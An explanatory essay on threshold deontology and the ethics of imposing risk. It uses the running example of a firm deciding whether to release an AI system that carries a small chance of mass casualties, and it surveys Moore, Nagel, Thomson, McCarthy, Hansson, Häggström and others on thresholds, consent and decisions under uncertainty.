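# Threshold deontology and whether any stakes could justify endangering the public for profit or a mission

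## What does it mean for a moral rule to give way when enough is at stake?

Threshold deontology holds that moral rules, such as those against killing or torturing an innocent person, apply even when breaking them would do more good than harm, but give way once the consequences of obeying become bad enough. Many philosophers call this view moderate deontology. Deontology is the family of theories on which some acts are wrong for reasons other than their results. Threshold deontology lies between consequentialism and absolutism. Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are, while absolutists hold that nobody may break certain moral rules, whatever the consequences.

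Suppose a firm has built an AI system that it could release next month. Its engineers estimate a one in a thousand chance that the system will cause a disaster and kill a million people. They also expect it to speed up drug research and save twenty thousand lives. Releasing it would be endangerment, which means exposing people to a risk of serious harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Two kinds of stakes weigh in favor of release. The commercial stakes are what investors, employees and the firm gain by going ahead or lose by stopping. The mission stakes are the public good that the firm says it will achieve, which here includes the new drugs and perhaps keeping a more dangerous developer from taking the lead.

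A consequentialist would compare the totals. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths means a thousand expected deaths, and the drugs save twenty thousand people, so if only deaths matter, the firm should go ahead with the release. This comparison relies on aggregation, which means adding up gains or losses that fall on different people.

An absolutist would ask what kind of act the release is. If it is murder, the twenty thousand are irrelevant. But it may not be murder. Nagel (1972) explains in *War and Massacre* that an absolute prohibition covers what we deliberately do to people, not everything that happens to them as a result of what we do. The Catholic doctrine of double effect similarly holds that one may sometimes knowingly cause as a side effect what one may never aim at as an end or a means. Nobody at the firm aims at the disaster, so an absolutist may have no absolute objection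 to the release.

A threshold deontologist would first ask whether the release breaks a moral rule at all, which philosophers dispute when the harm may never happen, and then whether twenty thousand lives are enough to override that rule. The risk a careful driver imposes on pedestrians is low enough to need no special justification, but hardly anyone would say the same of a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths.

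### Five lives and a city

The rules at issue are constraints, which forbid a kind of act even when it would have better consequences than refraining. The usual illustration is Transplant, a case described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007). A surgeon has five patients dying of organ failure and one healthy patient whose organs would save all five. If the choice affects nothing else, a consequentialist has to say that the surgeon should kill the healthy patient, which almost everyone else thinks is monstrous.

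Most people think a bystander may switch a runaway trolley away from five trapped workers and onto a track where it will kill one, so the trouble with the surgeon's case is not simply that one person dies for five. Deontologists disagree about what separates the two cases. Some point to the surgeon's intention, and others to the difference between starting a threat and redirecting one. Still others point out that the surgeon needs the victim's body, whereas the five workers would survive even if the man on the other track weren't there.

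A constraint against killing also applies when breaking it would reduce the total number of killings. Robert Nozick, the political philosopher, treated rights as "side constraints" on action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that, on this view, someone may not kill one person even when this is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three others. Nozick's reason was that people are separate. When one person is sacrificed for three others, no single person receives the net benefit.

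The stakes are higher in a case from Smilansky's *Can Deontologists Be Moderate?* (2003), in which terrorists will destroy a major city unless the authorities punish an innocent person. Suppose the punishment is death and the city has a million inhabitants. The authorities would be using an innocent person just as the surgeon would, yet many people who would never let the surgeon operate are much less sure here, and some think the authorities should go ahead. A deontologist who agrees with them must explain how the same rule can hold when five lives are at stake but give way when a million are.

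### Moore and the dam

The legal philosopher Michael Moore tried to give one in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989), an article that later became chapter 17 of the book *Placing Blame*. He was responding to the Landau Commission, an Israeli inquiry into how the country's General Security Service interrogated terrorist suspects. The commission concluded that the methods "are largely to be defended, both morally and legally", and that the service could carry on within existing law. Moore asked whether that was right, given that the interrogations were meant to extract information that might save many lives.

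Larry Alexander, one of the view's main critics, summarizes Moore's answer in *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander, 2000). According to this summary, some acts are wrong even though they produce a net balance of good, but they become permissible if the balance is great enough, especially if the good consists in averting something horrible rather than making people quite well off. For example, nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others from torture or death, but the torture becomes permissible if it would save a large enough number.

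Moore set the threshold very high because he thought that the greater the wrong, the worse the consequences have to be before averting them can justify it. Torturing an innocent person is about as bad as an act can be, so he thought that almost none of the decisions an interrogator really faces, and perhaps none at all, would reach the threshold. Below it, the ban on torture would operate "as absolutely as absolutism" (Moore, quoted in Cook 2017, *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*). In a footnote, Moore writes that an interrogator who believes that long-run benefits justify torturing an innocent child is exactly as mistaken as a terrorist who believes the same about killing civilians.

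Moore borrowed an image from the philosopher Joseph Raz to show how consequences can count without always making a difference. Water rises behind a dam but spills over only when it reaches the top. In Transplant, the deaths of the five patients are real losses and raise the water level, but they don't change what the surgeon may do. A million deaths would change it, because they would raise the water over the top of the dam.

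Cook points out that the dam image is misleading in one respect. Engineers choose a dam's height based on the water they expect, whereas a threshold deontologist first asks how serious a wrong the constraint forbids, and only then what would override it. The strength of a constraint, called its stringency, is usually measured by how much it takes to override the constraint. On Cook's account, that amount measures stringency but doesn't determine it. Many lives must be at stake to justify killing because killing is a grave wrong.

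### How high is the threshold?

Thomas Nagel did suggest a number. The 1972 text of *War and Massacre* has none, but in the version reprinted in *Mortal Questions*, which Cook quotes, Nagel describes a prohibition on deliberately killing an innocent person. It gives way only when only the killing would avert a great enough disaster, "say the deaths of fifty innocent people". Nagel offered fifty as an illustration and didn't argue for it over forty or five hundred. The best-known objection to threshold deontology is the suspicion that any such number must be arbitrary.

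It is also doubtful that Nagel was a threshold deontologist. In the original article, Nagel argued that we should keep to absolutist restrictions unless the case for breaking them is both overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain, and that in such a case it may become impossible to keep to them. Even then, the person who breaks one cannot claim to be justified: "It does not become all right." Nagel thought the world might put an innocent person in a moral blind alley, where every course of action is wrong, whereas a threshold deontologist holds that at least one course is permissible once the stakes pass the threshold. Nagel's demand for extreme certainty is still relevant, because the firm's figure of twenty thousand lives is a forecast.

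Nozick built his political philosophy on rights that nobody may override for the social good, but in a footnote he left open whether people might violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". He did not say how many deaths would count as such a horror. His refusal to commit to absolutism is still telling, because he was so strict about rights.

It helps to have a single quantity for comparing these positions. Call it the threshold ratio, *k*: the number of deaths that must be prevented for each death caused before the constraint gives way. If an act kills *n* people and prevents *m* deaths, the constraint gives way only when

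*m* ≥ *k* × *n*.

For a consequentialist who counts nothing but deaths, *k* is in effect 1, because any net saving of life justifies breaking the rule. For an absolutist, no number is high enough. Nagel's illustration gives a *k* of 50. Someone who condemns the surgeon but would let the authorities save the city has a *k* above 5 and no higher than a million. Most people's intuitions do little to narrow that range.

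The firm's release saves twenty thousand people and causes a thousand deaths on average, a ratio of 20 to 1. A consequentialist counting lives would approve it. It fails Nagel's threshold of 50 to 1, which would require the drugs to save fifty thousand people. This calculation treats a small chance of a million deaths as equivalent to a thousand certain deaths, which many deontologists would not accept.

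Any such ratio also depends on aggregation, the idea that losses to different people add up to a larger loss. Some philosophers, following John Taurek, have denied this because no single person suffers fifty deaths. If they are right, no number of losses ever reaches a threshold. But the same reasoning implies that saving five workers from the trolley is no better than saving one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few deontologists are willing to accept that.

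### Fixed thresholds and sliding scales

The simplest kind of threshold is a fixed level of awfulness beyond which every constraint loses its overriding force, however serious or trivial the wrong. A sliding threshold rises with the stringency of the constraint. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, stepping on a snail takes far less to justify than stepping on a baby. Samantha Brennan, another philosopher who defends thresholds, makes the same point by comparing a punch on the nose with a killing.

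A sliding threshold, which is higher for more serious wrongs, is much more plausible than a fixed one. If the threshold were fixed at fifty deaths, it would be wrong to lie to save forty-nine people, which is absurd. But a fixed threshold low enough to permit the lie would be too low to protect anyone from murder. Moore holds that the threshold slides, and Cook thinks most moderate deontologists agree.

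The threshold ratio also belongs with the sliding scale, because the required benefit grows with the number of victims. At a *k* of 50, killing ten people requires saving five hundred. A fixed threshold does not by itself scale this way. Suppose it is set at a thousand deaths and a thousand people are in danger. The constraint no longer applies, and if plain consequentialist arithmetic takes over, it would be permissible to kill nine hundred people to save the thousand. Threshold deontologists have not settled how to reason beyond the threshold, and some would still give extra weight to the deaths one causes. This matters greatly for an act that could kill a million people, because with a fixed threshold, a big enough emergency could justify almost any amount of harm, as long as the act prevented more harm than it caused.

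Threshold deontologists must also decide whether crossing the threshold permits the act or requires it. Alexander reports Moore's position as "permitted, and perhaps required". If the act is only permitted, an official who refuses to execute an innocent person does nothing wrong, even with a city at stake. Cook holds the stronger view that, beyond the threshold, preventing the disaster is right and standing by is wrong. Some threshold deontologists also set a threshold on our ordinary freedom to pursue our own projects, so that this freedom ends when using it would have terrible enough results.

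The difference between a permission and a requirement matters a good deal for the firm. An argument that the firm may release a system that passed the test does not establish that it must. If release is only permitted, nobody could fault the firm for holding the system back out of caution, but if release is required, the firm would do wrong by waiting.

### Infringing a right and violating it

Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing and violating a right helps explain what happens to the innocent person's right when the constraint gives way. Infringing a right means acting against it, whether or not the act is permissible, and violating a right means infringing it impermissibly. In an example of Joel Feinberg's, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a stranger's cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker infringes the owner's property rights but does not violate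 them. The surgeon who kills the healthy patient violates that patient's right to life. If the authorities may execute the innocent person to save the city, they infringe that person's right to life without violating it.

The alternative, which philosophers call specificationism, is to write the exceptions into the rule. The full rule is then "do not kill the innocent unless", followed by a long list of conditions. When one of those conditions holds, the killing goes against nobody's right. This view is tidier, but critics complain that the exceptions are made up after the fact. It also has an unattractive result in the city case, since the person on the scaffold would have no more complaint than someone the authorities had left alone. Thomson's terms allow us to say that something has still gone wrong. Cook, who writes of "permissible violations" where Thomson would write of infringements,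 holds that some wrongness remains even when the act is right overall, and that regret and reparations would be fitting afterwards.

### Those who refuse the threshold

Absolutists answer that the authorities must let the city burn. Kant endorsed the old saying "do justice though the world perish". Elizabeth Anscombe, who opposed Oxford's honorary degree for Harry Truman because of the atomic bombings, wrote that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends "is always murder". Plough's *The Problem with Nuclear Deterrence* explains that she meant murder should never be put in the balance, not that it weighs very heavily there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this as Kant's position plus some impatience with the question, which seems too quick. Nagel, writing during the Vietnam War, gave a reason for the impatience. He argued that once officials treat a massacre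 as one of the options, they can always ease their consciences with hopeful talk about future freedom and prosperity. Nagel also asked what one could say to the victim. A rescuer can tell a man in a burning building that she has to leave him to save the others, but nobody could tell the people of Hiroshima that burning them was needed to give their government a reason to surrender.

J. J. C. Smart objected in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973) that deontologists seem heartless, preferring "abstract conformity to a rule" to the prevention of avoidable suffering. This objection is hard to dismiss when a million lives are at stake. Bernard Williams, Smart's opponent in the same book, rejected utilitarianism but did not side with Kant either. He thought some situations are so monstrous that they lie beyond morality, and even beyond reason. In them we just act, and Williams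 expected that we would do what we had to. This may well be true to how a decent person would experience such a moment, but it is less useful to anyone who has time to think. A company planning a release has months, a board and a legal department, so it can deliberate before it puts the public in danger.

### Is it still deontology?

Smilansky argues that the idea of a moderate deontologist is a mistake, because a deontological constraint, properly understood, has to be overriding. Someone who obeys constraints below some level of harm and follows the consequences above it alternates between two moral theories, and is therefore a pluralist. In the terrorist case, the authorities may be right to punish the innocent person, but they cannot do it *as deontologists*, because punishing the innocent is a paradigm case of injustice. Smilansky accepts pluralism but objects that the label "moderate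 deontology" hides how mixed common-sense morality is.

Cook replies that Smilansky's phrase for the view, "half-and-half", understates how deontological it is. If the threshold is as high as Moore's or Nagel's, the moderate and the absolutist agree about nearly every choice anyone will face. Constraints also come first in the reasoning, since the threshold depends on how serious the wrong is. And the act's wrongness persists past the threshold, even though the disaster outweighs it. Cook thinks that calling the view pluralism would hide how firmly common sense opposes consequentialist excuses.

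Cook's case is weaker where he claims that, although a killing remains somewhat wrong above the threshold, letting people die below it is not wrong in any respect, because consequences have no moral significance until they reach the threshold. That is hard to accept when forty-nine people are about to die and the threshold is fifty. It also fits poorly with the comparison to a dam, since water presses on a dam long before it spills.

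A related worry is that the view collapses into consequentialism. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that a constraint with a threshold must in the end compare two sets of consequences, with the badness of breaking the constraint counted among them. Moore denied that the wrongness of one's own act counts in that way, and a calculation shows why he had a point. If a murder were simply fifty times as bad as an accidental death, it would be right to commit one murder to prevent two, since a hundred is more than fifty. A threshold deontologist with a *k* of 50 forbids this, because only two deaths are at stake. A consequentialist can copy that verdict by giving extra weight to what the agent does personally, and it may be possible to copy all the verdicts of a sliding scale in this way, in which case the two views would differ only in their reasons.

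In response to Smilansky's argument, Cook concedes that the view counts as deontology only if the threshold is high. If constraints outweighed consequences by something like 70 to 30, or 80 to 20, Smilansky's label might well be right, but Cook thinks that 50 to 1 is enough to escape it. A firm that would release its system whenever the expected lives saved were double the expected lives lost could say that it respects a moral threshold, but by Cook's test its policy would have a poor claim to be called deontology.

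## Is exposing people to a risk of harm already a breach of their rights?

The surgeon in Transplant knows whom the operation will kill. The firm with the new AI system doesn't intend any deaths, and its engineers estimate a 999 in a thousand chance that no disaster happens. Suppose the firm goes ahead and nothing goes wrong. If it infringed no one's rights, it is hard to see what constraint the twenty thousand lives would have had to override.

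### When nothing goes wrong

Perhaps only harm infringes a right. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) defended a right not to be caused harm. In one of her examples, a man comes home at nine, as he always does, and flips the light switch in his hallway. Through a series of unpredictable coincidences, this releases a small flash of lightning in the house next door and badly burns his neighbor. Thomson concluded that the man infringed the neighbor's right, though he was in no way at fault. In her usage, what people ought to do depends on what will in fact happen, whether or not they can know it. If it depended on what they knew, we could tell the man that flipping the switch will be wrong if we tell him what we know about it but fine if we keep quiet, which Thomson thought would be a very odd thing to say.

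A right not to be harmed is not infringed if no harm occurs. Thomson imagined playing Russian roulette on a man who never finds out about it, with no bullet under the firing pin. He would no doubt have preferred a bruise to that chance of death, but she argued that this preference does not make the risk a harm. She still thought it wrong to pull the trigger, simply because doing so imposed a high risk that nothing in the circumstances justified. On this view, the man can say that she acted wrongly, as anyone else can, but not that she infringed a right of his.

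Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, finds it hard to believe that playing Russian roulette on someone infringes no right if the gun doesn't fire. If the victim learned of the game, he would surely think the player had violated his rights. He or a passerby could have used force to stop it, the state could punish the player afterwards, and no amount of fun for the player would have justified it. Smith treats these as telltale signs that an act infringes a right. *Running Risks Morally* holds that a driver who runs a red light acts immorally even if she never hurts anyone, though Thomson could agree with that without accepting that the driver infringes anyone's rights.

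The firm also has to decide before anyone knows how things will turn out. Alexander, in *What to Do in a World Full of Risks*, observes that the real probability of an outcome is always either one or zero, and that our estimates reflect our limited information. If rights depend on what really happens, the same release infringes either nobody's right to life or a million people's, and the engineers can't find out which until it is too late. Thomson met a version of this difficulty in an earlier essay, *Imposing Risks*, in which she imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbor's death. She held that she ought not to have caused the death, but that it was permissible to turn on the stove. It is hard to see how both can be true, since she caused the death by turning on the stove.

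### A right not to be endangered

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that people have a right not to be put at risk. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of a 100-unit harm is as great a burden as the certainty of a one-unit harm. Infringing the right is permissible if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person put at risk. An ordinary drive burdens people along the road so little that the driver's convenience justifies it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as a critically injured passenger. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent is so serious that McCarthy thinks no amount of good would normally justify it, except in cases such as self-defense.

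This is a sliding threshold of the kind Moore and Brennan defend, extended to very small wrongs. How a probability should enter a constraint is a harder question than McCarthy's multiplication suggests. On this view, whoever exposes a person to a danger infringes her right at that moment, even if she comes through unharmed and never learns of it. If they lack a good enough reason, they violate her right, and she may use proportionate force to stop them.

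The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues that a right against being put at risk protects a person's autonomy, even if she is never harmed. If someone lays traps where you might walk, you have fewer safe paths to choose from even if you never step in one, and Oberdiek thinks imposing a risk narrows a person's options in a similar way. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, finds this inadequate. Oberdiek allows that a risk she never notices may leave her body and experience unchanged, and places the loss in her "normative life" instead. It is hard to say what that loss amounts to. A trap closes off a path because anyone who takes it gets hurt, but the man in the roulette case got up the next morning with every option he'd had the night before. Oberdiek's argument seems stronger for dangers that people know about, since they have to plan their lives around them.

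McCarthy's case for a right against risk rests on how much the right would explain, not on showing that a risk is a harm or a loss of freedom. Such a right would explain why a researcher needs a subject's consent before exposing her to radiation, why people may defend themselves against some risks and not others, and why the state may punish someone for creating a danger that harmed no one. Thomson has to explain each of these separately.

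### Why driving isn't forbidden

The obvious objection is that a right not to be put at risk would make ordinary life impossible. Every drive puts somebody at some risk, and so does making toast, since the toaster might start a fire that kills a neighbor, although Smith puts the odds on the order of one in billions. If every risk infringes a right and nobody may ever infringe a right, then nobody may drive or make toast. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Even if rights may sometimes be infringed, a right against every risk can look silly. Thomson described a man who clears his land by throwing a log into the highway. A neighbor walks there every morning, and perhaps the man infringes her rights. But someone in Hong Kong that day could also have changed his plans, flown in and tripped over the log. Thomson would rather avoid a theory on which the man infringes that person's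 rights too, along with those of everyone else who could have reached the highway.

Robert Nozick thought that risk posed serious problems for any theory of natural rights, including his own. Someone who treats rights as side constraints can't simply weigh a driver's convenience against a pedestrian's safety. Nozick explored whether people might impose risks on condition that they compensate those they harm. He also suggested, as Smith reports, that driving, mining and running trains differ from a very safe game of Russian roulette because they are valuable to society and a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith doubts this explanation, since making toast would be just as innocent if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and a village could not make roulette acceptable by turning it into a cherished tradition.

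McCarthy answers that a right against risk leads to paralysis only if rights are absolute, which they aren't. Like Feinberg's hiker in the blizzard, a man who will die without a small dose of a drug may take it from a neighbor who is away on vacation. If a property right can give way to save a life, a right against a one-in-a-million risk can give way for a much smaller benefit.

Smith replies that this makes rights too weak. Toast's only advantage over plain bread is a small pleasure, and a right that gives way to a small pleasure hardly seems worth having. McCarthy fairly answers that the burden is tiny too. If a life is valued at ten million dollars, which is in the range American regulators use, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is valued at one cent. McCarthy also suspects that we take risks to others less seriously than we should, especially tiny risks to large numbers of people, and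 that acknowledging trivial infringements might correct this. Still, a threshold deontologist who follows McCarthy has to accept that the pleasure of a slice of toast can override many of our rights, which makes them far weaker than the constraint in Transplant.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson also starts from a right not to be put at risk that other considerations can override, but he has a different test for when they do. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), he proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers put a pedestrian at risk, but she takes taxis, buys food that came by truck, and may sometimes drive too. This explains why driving is acceptable better than an account that has to find enough good in each trip. Hansson's test is less favorable to the AI firm, because the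 people the firm endangers don't get to endanger it in return, and some of them will never be able to afford the new drugs. The firm would have to show that the arrangement also works to their advantage, and not only that it saves a large number of lives in total.

### Only high risks, or only careless ones

A simpler way to avoid paralysis is to say that people have a right only against high risks. On this view, a victim of Russian roulette has a complaint even if he is unharmed, but someone making toast doesn't infringe her neighbor's rights, because the risk is tolerable.

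It is hard to say where the line should go, or even what to measure. Someone who trips over a log might get a bruise, a broken arm or a broken neck, so Thomson denied that there is any such thing as *the* size of the risk that the man imposed. And wherever the line goes, a player can keep the risk below it. Smith supposes that the line is at one in five hundred thousand, and that the player picks at random from a hundred thousand six-chamber revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it. The chance of death is then one in six hundred thousand, so the player infringes no right against high risks, but a bystander would still be entitled to knock the gun away.

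McCarthy discusses a similar pair of cases, in which a Sunday drive for pleasure and a game of roulette with a million chambers impose the same one-in-a-million risk of death on the same man. He suggests that the game seems worse because the player intends the risk, while the driver only foresees it. Holm (2016) defends a variant in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*. As Smith summarizes it, the player acts partly because the game imposes a risk, and the driver doesn't. Smith gives two counterexamples. In one, a man with a broken toaster plays the hundred-thousand-revolver game only because someone has offered him a slice of toast to do so. He has no wish to endanger anybody, but what he does is hardly any better. In the other, a man who doesn't want toast switches on his toaster purely to expose his neighbor to a tiny risk. He is plainly malicious, but if the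 neighbor broke his fingers to stop him, we would side with the man.

The view that only high risks infringe rights faces another problem when many people are exposed. McCarthy imagines a man who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbor faces a one-in-a-hundred-thousand risk of death. If he pours it into the river, a million people each face a one-in-a-million risk. If the neighbor's risk counts as high and the risk to each person along the river doesn't, the man infringes a right by using the pond but not by using the river. Yet if the million risks are independent, using the river has a more than 60 percent chance of killing someone.

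The firm's release is a river case on a much larger scale. If the million victims could be any of the world's eight billion people, the release gives each person about a one-in-eight-million chance of dying in the disaster. That is an eighth of the risk that McCarthy's Sunday driver imposes on the man by the road. If the line is drawn to permit the drive, then the firm infringes nobody's right against high risks, even though the release causes a thousand deaths on average. This is a strong reason not to draw the line by each person's probability of harm. McCarthy's alternative is to count a slight infringement for everyone exposed and let their rights add up to a stronger constraint. This depends on aggregation, which McCarthy admits is notoriously unclear within theories of rights.

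Smith keeps the line but measures risk differently. Smith counts a risk as high if the harm would be a normal outcome of the act, one that needs no special explanation. The bullet has to be in some chamber, so the man's death would need no such explanation. If a neighbor dies because someone made toast, we would want to know what went wrong with the wiring and why nobody put out the fire or raised the alarm. Neither the number of revolvers nor the size of the group exposed to a danger changes whether a death would be normal. If it would be normal for somebody downstream to die, then it would be normal for some particular person to die, and that person has a complaint.

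The firm's disaster is like the toaster fire if it could happen only through a string of unrelated failures. It looks more like the bullet if the engineers say "one in a thousand" because they don't know how the system will behave. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, argues that no finite amount of testing can cover the situations an AI model will meet after release, and notes that unsuspected abilities tend to emerge for months afterwards. That favors the comparison with the bullet, at least for the most capable systems. But a measure on which a hundred thousand revolvers are as risky as one can't be the only measure that matters, because a firm that made its system a thousand times safer might count as no less risky. Smith accepts that probability is also a legitimate measure of risk, and that adding revolvers may make the game less bad.

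Another way to narrow the right is to limit it to risks that people impose carelessly. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory* sketches an interpretation of negligence law on which people have a right not to be exposed to certain types of risk, but the duty to compensate arises only when the exposure causes harm. If the relevant risks are the careless ones, a drunk driver infringes the rights of everyone on the road even if he gets home without hitting anything, while a sober driver who keeps to the speed limit doesn't.

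This fits common sense well, and it would oblige the firm to take reasonable precautions before release. But it still requires weighing, because how much care is due depends partly on how much is at stake. Defining the right therefore already involves part of the judgment about the threshold. And a firm that had done everything it could to make the system safe might still face a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths. Its care would not settle whether it may release the system.

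### Using people and endangering them

Larry Alexander is one of the deontologists who think the core wrong is using people as means, so he would say the firm is looking for the wrong kind of constraint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he wrote with Michael Moore describes a right not to have one's body, labor or talents used without one's consent. The surgeon in Transplant infringes this right, but the bystander who switches the trolley doesn't, because he uses nobody. On this view, norms based on consequences govern killings and injuries that don't use anyone. Those norms usually forbid such acts anyway, since killing people seldom does more good than harm.

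The firm doesn't need anyone to die to develop its drugs. Endangering people is a side effect of the release, so on this view we should judge the release by its expected results, as a consequentialist would, and by that test it is permissible. The threshold ratio doesn't apply, because the release breaks no constraint that would need overriding. Someone who lives through the release unharmed can't complain that the firm used her. She can object only that the risk wasn't worth taking, and anyone else could make the same objection.

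This view is simple, but it gives bystanders very little protection. The philosopher Philippa Foot described a hospital that could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient whom the staff can't move. Most people think it would be wrong to make the gas. A ban on using people can't explain why, because the hospital has no use for this patient, and the five would be better off if the room were empty. The view would also allow the firm to release a system that it expected to kill nineteen thousand people, so long as it expected to save twenty thousand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that many other deontologists find the view too narrow, because they regard the ban on killing the innocent as a paradigm example of a constraint.

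An intermediate view is possible. Walen, in *Transcending the Means Principle*, argues that people whom an act would harm as a side effect have claims against it, but much weaker ones than people whom it would use. Walen compares each case with what would happen if the person weren't there. Without the healthy patient in Transplant, the surgeon couldn't save the five at all, so respecting the patient's refusal leaves them no worse off than if he had never come to the hospital. Without the patient in Foot's case, the hospital could make its gas and save everyone else, so respecting that patient's claim deprives the five of a rescue they would otherwise have had. Walen thinks this is why such claims must be weaker. *The Scope of the Means Principle*, which examines Jonathan Quong's defense of the principle, describes it as an "especially stringent" constraint on harmful use, which also leaves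 room for a less stringent constraint on other harms.

A threshold deontologist could express this by setting a higher ratio *k* for using people than for endangering them. If *k* is 50 for killing someone as a means and 10 for side effects, the release is permissible at 20 to 1, while a plan to kill a thousand people for their organs at the same ratio is not. Walen's argument doesn't supply these numbers, but it gives a reason for the ratios to differ, and it means that the firm has something to justify even though it uses nobody.

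The claim that the firm uses nobody may also be false. Suppose the firm knows its tests will miss some dangerous behavior and counts on the public to discover it. Then part of the good it expects, a safer system later, comes from experimenting on people now. On Alexander's account, as the encyclopedia describes it, benefits that someone obtains by using people can't count in favor of the act. It is debatable whether learning from bystanders' accidents amounts to using their bodies or labor. If it does, releasing a system partly to find out what goes wrong is harder to justify than accepting a danger the firm can't remove.

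### Who would have to agree?

Alexander and McCarthy agree that consent can make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. Häggström uses an example to show how strange it would be to do without consent. A taxi driver reaches a bridge that is starting to lift and asks a passenger and two family members whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no, but at least the driver asked. In August 2025, Häggström compared this with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's decision whether to release GPT-5, about which Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at risk.

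If the firm needed each person's consent, it could never release anything that carried a risk to the whole public, because one refusal out of eight billion would be enough to stop it. The same rule would have stopped most large engineering projects, and Häggström thinks technological progress would halt. He also cites Hansson's point that any arrangement weaker than a veto for each person "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", so it would be inappropriate to call it informed consent.

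McCarthy responds by separating seeking consent from obtaining it. When the good at stake isn't enough to justify a risk, only the person's actual consent can make it permissible. When the good is enough, people should still ask first, other things being equal, but may go ahead if asking would be too onerous. For example, the man who takes his neighbor's drug can't reach her in time to ask, and a driver can't be expected to track down everyone who might be on the road that day.

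The firm can't contact eight billion people one by one either, but it has months, and the public can be asked collectively through legislatures and elections, as Häggström wants. Medicine's model of informed consent may fit large projects poorly, but he denies that AI companies may therefore proceed without "democratically legitimate collective consent". He adds that even if their plans succeed, they are likely to disrupt every part of the labor market and transform the rest of society, so the public has a stake in the decision whether or not there is a catastrophe. Real consent would require elections with AI risk at the center of the campaigns and voters who understand the issue, none of which he saw in August 2025.

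Collective consent can't do everything individual consent does. A passenger who tells the taxi driver to jump gives up her own complaint, but a majority that votes for the release doesn't give up the complaints of those who voted against it. Nor does a vote in one country waive the rights of people in another. If the dissenters and the people abroad each have a right against the risk, someone still has to show that enough is at stake to override it. A vote could show that the decision was not the firm's alone and, if Hansson is right about fair systems of risk-taking, could help make the arrangement fair to those who lost the vote.

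## How does a threshold work when the harm is only probable?

Even if endangering people infringes their rights, or at least risks infringing them, a threshold deontologist still has to say how the probability of harm affects whether the act is permissible. This involves two separate thresholds. The first, which an absolutist can also accept, is a probability cut-off that sets how likely an act must be to breach a constraint before the constraint applies to it. The second, which an absolutist must reject, is the threshold ratio *k*, which sets how much must be at stake before a constraint that does apply gives way.

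The firm's release shows how much depends on keeping them apart. Let *k* be 50. If the cut-off is 5 percent, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster falls below it and the constraint doesn't apply. If we then judge the release by its expected consequences alone, it is justified as long as the drugs save more than a thousand people. If the cut-off is one in ten thousand, the constraint applies. If it applies in full, as though the firm were sure to kill the million, the drugs would have to save fifty million people. The earlier figure of fifty thousand came from using no cut-off and multiplying the million deaths by their probability. So with the same *k*, the same release has to save about a thousand people, fifty thousand or fifty million, depending on how we treat the probability.

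Any method has to work with what people know when they act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* begins with Frank Jackson's case of a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it but won't cure it completely. Of drugs B and C, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, and Jill can't tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe A, though she knows that one of the others would be better.

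### Two skiers

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and who can be stopped only by shooting him dead. The absolutist theory they consider lets you kill someone who is trying to murder ten people, but never someone who endangers them innocently. You can't be sure whether this skier knows he will set off an avalanche. If the theory forbids every act that has any chance of killing an innocent person, the problem of paralysis returns. If it forbids only acts that are certain to kill one, it forbids almost nothing, because almost nothing is certain. The obvious repair seems to be a cut-off probability somewhere in between.

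Suppose the cut-off is 5 percent, and two skiers are on different paths, each above a different group of ten people. Each skier has a 4 percent chance of being innocent, independently of the other. You may shoot either skier alone, but shooting both carries a 7.84 percent chance (1 − 0.96 × 0.96) of killing at least one innocent person. That is over the cut-off, so you may not shoot both. Threshold deontologists who use a cut-off face the same problem, because once the constraint applies in full, a *k* of 50 requires saving at least fifty lives, and shooting both skiers saves only twenty.

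Sometimes two acts that are fine separately are wrong together. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes a bomb that a technician can defuse by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but which explodes if she cuts both. The skiers are different from the wires because shooting one doesn't affect what happens when you shoot the other. Huemer thinks that if each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, it must be right to do both.

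Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, answers that deontologists judge one choice at a time. They hold that you shouldn't lie now even if lying is the only way to avoid a situation in which you would tell five equally bad lies, so they needn't add up the risks of separate choices either. Jackson and Smith also imagine a marksman good enough to kill both skiers with one bullet. Tarsney replies that the marksman still makes two choices and carries them out with one movement. But if he can't shoot the skiers separately, and has to kill both with one bullet or spare both, he faces a single choice with a 7.84 percent chance of killing an innocent person, and he may not fire. Whether he may fire that bullet therefore depends on whether he could have shot the skiers separately, which Tarsney admits is extremely counterintuitive.

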